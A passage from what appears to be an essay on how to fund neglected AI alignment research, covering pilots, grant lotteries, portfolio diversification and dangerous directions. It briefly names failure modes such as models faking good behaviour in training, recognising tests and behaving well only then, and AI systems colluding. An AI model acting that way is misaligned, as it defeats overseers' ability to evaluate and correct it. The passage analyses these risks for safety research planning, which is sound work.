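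UK AISI announced the awards on 20 February 2026, so it is too early to judge the research. The number of applications is evidence that people in other fields are interested, but not that their ideas are good. A fair measure of success would be how many of the newcomers still work on alignment two years after their grants end, and whether anyone outside their own discipline uses their results. A second round is unlikely this year, though UK AISI expects to offer other academic grants. An economist who became interested too late for the first round may move on before another one opens.

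### Letting AI systems search

AI agents can now try far more ideas than any of these programmes. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for training methods that reduce each of ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the problems.

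The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favors the agents because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' winner was the best of about 150 scored attempts. If 150 equally good methods were scored with some random error, the top score would be more than two and a half standard deviations too high. But the winning methods also improved results on tests the agents had never seen, so luck can't explain all of the gain.

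Neither starting from human ideas nor exploring a wider variety of ideas improved the agents' results. When Chen and colleagues made agents discard any method that another model judged too familiar, the winning methods became more novel than the human ideas and sometimes performed better. At about $4 an hour, agents could test many neglected methods this way. But they need a benchmark, so they can't yet do the same for a direction like agent foundations.

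### Judging posts a year later

The forum LessWrong holds an annual review in which users vote on which posts from the previous calendar year have lasted best. AE Studio's agenda, posted in December 2023, became eligible at the end of 2024. The site features the top 50 or so posts prominently and runs prediction markets on which posts will make the list.

Comparing a post's original score, the market's forecast and the later vote could show whether anyone can predict which ideas a community will still value. But the vote comes only one or two years after the post, while studies of sleeping beauties cover five or more. Forgotten posts are also unlikely to attract voters. The voters are largely the same people who read the post when it was new, so they may repeat their original mistake.

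### The records that are missing

None of these programmes appears to have published a comparison between the work it chose and similar work it turned down. Without one, nobody can tell whether a programme is good at finding undervalued ideas or would have done as well by choosing at random.

A list of successes and failures would not be enough to judge these searches, because crucial ideas are so rare. If each idea has a 1% chance of success, a programme that tries ten will have no successes about 90% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, it will have none about 99% of the time. About 300 ideas in a row would have to fail before a funder could be 95% confident that the success rate was below 1%. The Alignment Project's 60 grants and AE Studio's ten original ideas total less than a quarter of that.

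Funders can learn faster by tracking more common outcomes, such as whether an independent group has confirmed a result or another team has started using it. Suppose 12 of the Alignment Project's 60 funded ideas (20%) reach that point, compared with 37 of the roughly 740 it rejected (5%). That difference would be too large to attribute to chance. Some of it would be due to the funding itself, so the fairest comparison is with rejected ideas that were funded elsewhere.

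To make such comparisons possible, a funder would need to keep:

- every application, with the reviewers' scores and reasons from the time
- a forecast for each funded idea, including what result would count as failure
- the simplest rival method, and how the idea performed against it
- any harm the work caused or made easier
- what became of both funded and rejected ideas after two and five years, preferably judged by people who don't know which received money.

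Funders can't leave the search for neglected work to outside reviewers working from public sources. Arb Research's entry on AE Studio, for example, first listed real papers under invented titles.

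## How should funders divide money among directions they cannot rank?

Records like these take years to build, and funders have to spend money in the meantime. They usually have some opinion about the options, but not one strong enough to put all their money on. A grantmaker may think one direction is better than another and still see a one-in-four chance that the reverse is true.

### Spreading money by estimated promise

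If returns are logarithmic and the stakes are equal, the best budget for each direction is proportional to its chance of mattering, *p*:

budget = total money × p ÷ (sum of p over all directions)

This rule produced the 80–20 split between Directions A and B. Under the same rule, a funder who has $60 million for three directions and puts their chances at 30%, 20% and 10% would give them $30 million, $20 million and $10 million.

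If the estimates are right, splitting the money equally would achieve as much as the best split of a budget 8% smaller. If they have the order exactly backwards, following them would achieve only as much as the best split of a budget 31% smaller. The funder can lose more by following bad estimates than it can gain by following good ones, so it should allow for its doubts before dividing the money. With a 25% chance that the order is backwards, the averaged chances are 25%, 20% and 15%, and the budgets become $25 million, $20 million and $15 million.

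The logarithmic curve overstates the value of small grants, because it implies that even a tiny sum achieves something. If each of 20 directions needs $1 million to support a working team, dividing $10 million equally among them may achieve nothing, while fully funding ten of them gives ten teams a chance. A funder in that position should drop some directions completely, even if the choice is almost arbitrary.

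Medical research offers some evidence that modest grants to lower-ranked projects can be good value. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes how extra US government money let the national heart institute fund 165 grants that had missed its usual cut-off. These grants were shorter and smaller than the 458 that had met it, but their citation impact per dollar was not measurably different. But they went to medical scientists in an established field, and an alignment researcher starting alone in a direction no one else is working on may need much more money to make progress.

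### Hits-based giving

In 2016 Open Philanthropy said it was willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail, if the possible benefit was large enough. Karnofsky called this "hits-based giving" and compared it to venture capital, where a few enormous successes pay for all the failures. His examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's crop research, which helped start the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of crucial early work on the contraceptive pill.

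A funder that wants big successes can't require ideas to have strong evidence or expert agreement, because those that do are usually funded already. Open Philanthropy planned to rely on staff who knew a field deeply and to have few decision-makers, because compromise among many people rarely produces a bold bet. It still wanted to know the best objections to an idea, and considered it a bad sign if no expert agreed with it.

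A $1 million grant with a 5% chance of producing $100 million in benefits is worth more on average than one certain to produce $3 million. But we hear about the famous examples because they succeeded, so they can't show how often such bets succeed. *How many hits does hits-based giving get* proposed a study of the success rate and offered $1,500 to get it done.

Without such a count, a bad hits-based funder can look like a good one for a long time, because hits are so rare that even a good funder may have none after 50 grants. Funders also need some evidence that arrives before a hit to choose which unlikely ideas to back, since willingness to fail doesn't help them choose.

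### What a pilot is worth

A pilot is a small grant meant to show whether a larger one is worthwhile. Suppose a direction has a 5% chance of being good. A follow-up grant costs 10 and returns 200 if the direction is good and nothing otherwise. Funding it blind breaks even:

0.05 × 200 − 10 = 0

Now add a pilot that costs 1, detects 80% of good directions and wrongly passes 10% of bad ones. The chance that the direction is good and passes is 0.05 × 0.8 = 4%. The chance that it is bad and passes is 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5%. The funder pays for the follow-up only in those 13.5% of cases, so the expected gain is

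0.04 × 200 − 0.135 × 10 − 1 = 5.65

The pilot rejects one in five good directions, but it spares the funder the cost of a follow-up 86.5% of the time. Most follow-ups fail, since a direction that passes the pilot has about a 30% chance of being good. A funder that runs ten such pilots has about a two-in-three chance of no successes.

Whether a pilot is worth running depends on the starting odds and on how good the test is:

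| Situation | Gain if funded blind | Gain with a pilot |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0 | 5.65 |
| Payoff is 100 instead of 200 | −5 | 1.65 |
| Chance of being good is 20% | 30 | 28.6 |
| Chance of being good is 0.1% | −9.8 | −1.85 |
| Pilot passes half of all directions, good or bad | 0 | −1 |

With the original costs and payoff, a pilot is the best choice when the direction's chance of being good is between about 1.3% and 17%. Above 17%, it is better to fund the direction without a pilot, because the payoff lost by rejecting a fifth of the good directions exceeds the money the pilot saves. Below 1.3%, even a pilot isn't worth its cost. The medical base rate of 1 in 1,000 is far below that threshold, so a funder needs some reason to believe in a neglected direction before paying to test it.

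Critics of small grants worry about the last row of the table. A grant can be too small to test anything, which leaves its result mostly to chance. Suppose a new training method succeeds on 60% of tasks and the old one on 50%. Trying each on 20 tasks would show a statistically significant improvement only about 9% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take nearly 400 tasks per method.

Testing on more tasks costs little if the pilot only has to run an existing model, as with activation steering. It doesn't help much if the uncertain part is whether the result holds in a larger model, as with pretraining data. A funder should therefore work out what the test needs before setting the size of the grant. If a meaningful test costs nearly as much as the follow-up, the funder should treat the decision as one large bet.

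Pilots also fail if the researcher has to find another job while waiting for the follow-up grant. A funder can promise that grant in advance, on condition that the pilot produces an agreed result. Faster review also helps. The UK Metascience Unit, the British government's research-on-research team, tried having applicants review one another's proposals, and *A year in metascience (2025)* reports that this shortened the process by about three months.

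### Lotteries and lone enthusiasts

Many proposals will look about equally good, and some funders now choose among them by lottery. In a typical *partial lottery*, reviewers accept the best proposals, reject the worst and draw lots for the rest. Other funders, including the Volkswagen Foundation, draw lots among all proposals above a quality threshold.

The case for a lottery is that the usual ranking is already partly random. Wang cites an analysis of 2,705 Australian grant applications that simulated choosing different reviewers. Of the 620 that won funding, 59% would have lost in some of the simulations. Only 9% of all the applications won every time.

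A badly designed lottery adds its own arbitrariness. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that if every proposal above a threshold has the same chance, one can lose to another that is clearly weaker. The three-tier version has a different problem, which is that a small change in score near a tier boundary can sharply change a proposal's chance. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah give an example with two awards and eight proposals in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026). One proposal wins outright and two others have a 50% chance each. If one reviewer raises another proposal's score by one point, it joins the draw and its chance jumps from zero to a third. In real review data, they found that a one-point change could shift a proposal's chance by more than 30 percentage points.

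Their remedy is to let the chance of funding rise steadily with the score. In one of their examples, which has four proposals and two awards, the rule is

chance of funding = 2 × score − 0.6

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. A score of 0.4 gives a 20% chance and a score of 0.7 gives an 80% chance. The funder adjusts the number subtracted so that the chances add up to the number of awards. This is similar to spreading money by estimated promise, except that each winner gets a full-sized grant, so it also avoids starving good teams.

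Most evidence on what lotteries achieve concerns who applies and who wins. In 2022, the British Academy began using a lottery for small humanities and social science grants. Applications rose by about 70%, and the winners came from a wider range of backgrounds and universities, according to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). The Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because three years was too short to judge the research. In Germany, holding a lottery before peer review raised women's chance of success by almost a quarter, according to Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’* (2025).

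Britain's Natural Environment Research Council saw much smaller effects. UKRI's *Analysis of the influence of the partial randomisation intervention* (2025) found slightly narrower gaps between groups of applicants than before, but the difference was not statistically significant and depended heavily on the results of the particular draws. The UK Metascience Unit considers the evidence too weak to call partial lotteries highly effective.

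None of this shows that lotteries find better research, and Wang gives a reason to doubt it. Wang took 10,625 machine-learning papers that a leading conference had rejected and asked which of them a funder should have rescued. Each rule below rescued a number of papers equal to 10% of those accepted that year. The table compares the rescued papers' later citations with those of papers picked at random from the rejects:

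| Rule for choosing | Gain over a lottery, in citation percentile points |
|---|---|
| Highest average score | 6.6 |
| Highest single score | 5.6 |
| Most disagreement among reviewers | 1.9 |
| One unusually enthusiastic reviewer | −1.1 |

Only the first two results are clearly different from zero. Reviewers' average scores therefore contained useful information about papers they had rejected. Most funders hold their lottery among proposals that pass a threshold, so they throw away less of this information than Wang's lottery did.

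The last row weakens the case for wildcards, which let one reviewer overrule a panel. After adjusting for the average score, Wang found that a lone enthusiast's support predicted citations no better than chance. But Wang inferred enthusiasm from scores, and a reviewer with only one wildcard to use may draw on knowledge that a score does not express. Wang also could not find citation records for about 30% of the rejected papers, and compared average citations, whereas wildcards are meant to catch rare, extreme successes. A funder could reasonably keep a few wildcards, but most of its extra money should go to the runners-up.

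The best reason for an alignment funder to use a lottery is to learn what its money achieves. If chance decides between similar proposals, the funder can fairly compare the winners' later results with the losers'. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one in the earlier example (20% compared with 5%), it would need about 72 proposals in each group. The Alignment Project's shortlist had 101 altogether, so several funders would probably need to pool their results.

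### Backing people instead of projects

A funder that can't rank directions may still be able to recognise good researchers and let them choose what to work on. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, was almost certain to fail. The NIH awarded the grant but advised Capecchi to drop the third project. He put nearly all his effort into it and succeeded within four years. The reviewers of his renewal application wrote that they were glad he hadn't followed their advice, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

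In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) looked for this effect in a larger group. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds biologists for about five years at a time, lets them change projects and is lenient at the first review. If it ends their funding, they get two years to wind down. NIH grants typically last three to five years and pay for a particular project. The study compared 73 scientists HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who mostly relied on NIH grants.

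The researchers' preferred estimate is that an HHMI appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39% and the number in the most-cited 1% by 97%. HHMI scientists also published about 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before. One would expect more hits and more flops if the scientists were taking bigger risks.

HHMI chose exceptional people, which makes the effect hard to measure. Before their appointments, its scientists had averaged 8.5 papers in the top 1%, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners. The study adjusts for this by giving more weight to prize winners who resembled the HHMI group and by comparing how each person's output changed. The estimated effect ranges from 44% with a simple before-and-after comparison to 162% with no adjustment for earlier success. HHMI may also have spotted people who were about to do their best work anyway.

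The study can't fully separate the effects of freedom and extra funding, because HHMI also gave its scientists generous budgets. Per dollar, they did not publish more papers than NIH-funded researchers.

A new alignment researcher also has no list of famous papers for a funder to judge. Long grants therefore best suit people who have already done good work, perhaps in another field, and pilot grants best suit people who haven't. Freedom to change projects is easier to copy. A funder can allow it in any grant at almost no cost, and a researcher who discovers three months into a one-year grant that an idea doesn't work can spend the remaining nine months on something better.

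### How ten projects can be one bet

Spreading money over many projects protects a funder only if the projects don't all fail for the same reason. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates this with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in 10 billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten cases if they are perfectly correlated, so that nine of the safeguards add no protection.

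Research projects can share a weakness in the same way. Suppose each of ten projects relies on an assumption that has a 50% chance of being true. If its assumption is true, a project has a 20% chance of working, and otherwise it fails.

| How the projects divide | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| All ten share one assumption | 45% |
| Five share one assumption and five share another | 56% |
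| Each has its own assumption | 65% |

Every row averages one success, but diversifying makes it less likely that the funder ends up with none. This matters most when one success would be enough. Diversifying can even justify backing weaker ideas. If the second assumption in the middle row had only a 25% chance of being true, the five-and-five split would still be as likely to produce at least one success as putting all ten projects on the first.

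### Sorting by assumption instead of topic

Funders usually sort their grants by topic, which can hide shared assumptions. Suppose a funder divides $10 million equally among red-teaming, a comparison of safety training methods, a benchmark for honesty, a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, and a theory of when a weak supervisor can check a strong system. Although the topics differ, red-teaming, the training comparison and the benchmark all judge a model by how it behaves in tests. If models learn to recognise tests and behave well only then, $6 million of research could fail at once.

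The funder can find such overlaps by listing, for each grant, what must be true for the work to help with much more capable systems. It can then suppose one assumption at a time is false and add up the money in grants that would still be useful. If most of the money depends on one assumption, the next grant should go to work that doesn't need it.

Some funders already publish part of this information. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, a research agenda for 2026, acknowledges that its section on measurements and interventions assumes people can reliably check a system's work. In a separate section, Schmidt Sciences asks for methods that would still work when they can't. An applicant or a rival funder can see which projects depend on that assumption.

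Dung and Mai carried out a fuller version of this exercise. They judged seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail:

- Companies won't accept the extra cost of safety.
- AI abilities become extreme or improve in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour in general.
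- Checking an answer is about as hard as producing it.
- Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations.

Training on human ratings, training on an AI system's ratings, and having a weaker model supervise a stronger one all fail under the same five conditions. Funding all three therefore gives much less protection than it seems to. Debate and representation engineering, a family of methods that includes activation steering, share only the last of those conditions.

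In the same table, representation engineering and Scientist AI, the proposed system without goals, share no definite weakness. Nobody knows whether the two could work together in one system, but even if they can't, a funder can pay for both now and let developers choose later.

The table is a rough first attempt. It shows no problems with deception or collusion for iterated amplification, in which people break a hard task into easier ones for AI systems, although both could occur according to the text. It also treats every condition as equally likely. The method is more useful than the particular marks, which a funder should replace with its own.

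One person's list will also leave out whatever that person takes for granted. This is a good reason to have several funders, provided they use different advisers. A large funder can create some of this variety itself by giving outsiders their own budgets to distribute, as Manifund does with its "regrantors". There is modest evidence that individual discretion does no great damage. Programme directors at ARPA-E, an American energy research agency, choose projects themselves and favour proposals that divide reviewers. Wang cites a study that found no significant harm to short-term project performance.

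### Is there time to explore?

Exploration pays off later, so people who expect very powerful AI soon tend to value it less. In the pilot example, halving the payoff reduces the expected gain from 5.65 to 1.65. The pilot is still barely worthwhile, but it would lose money if the payoff fell below about 59.

Current evidence supports this concern. Anthropic argues that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development so that alignment research can keep up, which suggests that the research may otherwise fall behind. Exploration can also be slow. Azoulay and colleagues found that HHMI scientists began to pull ahead only four to five years after their appointments, which is a long time in AI.

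The opposing argument is that AI also makes exploration cheaper. The Claude agents that searched for better training methods cost about $4 an hour. Available funding is growing too. Philanthropic spending on AI safety has recently grown by about 60% a year, and Anthropic's shareholders will probably be able to sell their shares by mid-2027.

Suppose the payoff halves, but AI cuts the cost of a pilot from 1 to 0.1 and of a follow-up from 10 to 5. The expected gain is then

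0.04 × 100 − 0.135 × 5 − 0.1 ≈ 3.2

This is much better than 1.65 but still below the original 5.65. Even if pilots and follow-ups were free, the gain would be only 4, so lower research costs can't make up for the lost payoff on any single direction.

Per dollar, though, exploration becomes more attractive. The original pilot and its possible follow-up cost 2.35 on average and gain 2.4 per unit spent, while the cheaper version costs less than 0.8 and gains 4.2 per unit. A funder limited mainly by money should therefore explore more than before. The cheaper version's lower total payoff matters more if the funder is short of ideas worth testing or people able to judge them.

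A shortage of people currently looks like a bigger problem than a shortage of money. Coefficient Giving is limited mainly by staff time, and AI agents can cheaply test only ideas that come with a benchmark. New funding would therefore probably do more good if part of it paid for people who can make vague ideas testable. Their work would also give AI agents better experiments to run as the agents improve.

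Some donors would prefer to save most of their money and later buy large amounts of research done by AI systems. This could be a good plan if those systems are trustworthy by then and computing power is still for sale. But without earlier exploration, the donors would know less about what research to ask for and would probably fund whatever was fashionable.

A portfolio can depend on an assumption about how much time is left. A fast AI transition would make every grant useless if they all need ten years to produce results, while a funder who supports only work on next year's models will have little to show for the extra time if a government imposes a slowdown. Combining quick pilots with a few long grants to people covers both possibilities better than either would alone.

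### When a neglected direction is dangerous

In the pilot example, a failed direction has a value of zero, but neglected work can also do harm, for instance by speeding up the development of dangerous systems. If each follow-up had a 5% chance of causing a harm of 840, the expected gain of 5.65 would disappear. That harm is about four times the benefit of a success, which is not an extreme assumption when the worst outcome is a catastrophe.

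Several of the strategies above make this problem worse. A lottery doesn't screen out dangerous proposals, long grants with few conditions let researchers move into dangerous work, and independent funders give a dangerous proposal more chances to be funded. If ten funders each have a 5% chance of overlooking the danger in a proposal, there is about a 40% chance at least one will approve it.

Funders should therefore judge a project's potential for harm separately from its promise. They can disagree about which strange ideas might work, and one enthusiast should be enough for a small grant. But they should share specific concerns about danger, and check for danger before any lottery and again before each follow-up grant. A successful pilot may be the first sign that a method is powerful enough to be dangerous, and stopping is easiest before the larger grant.
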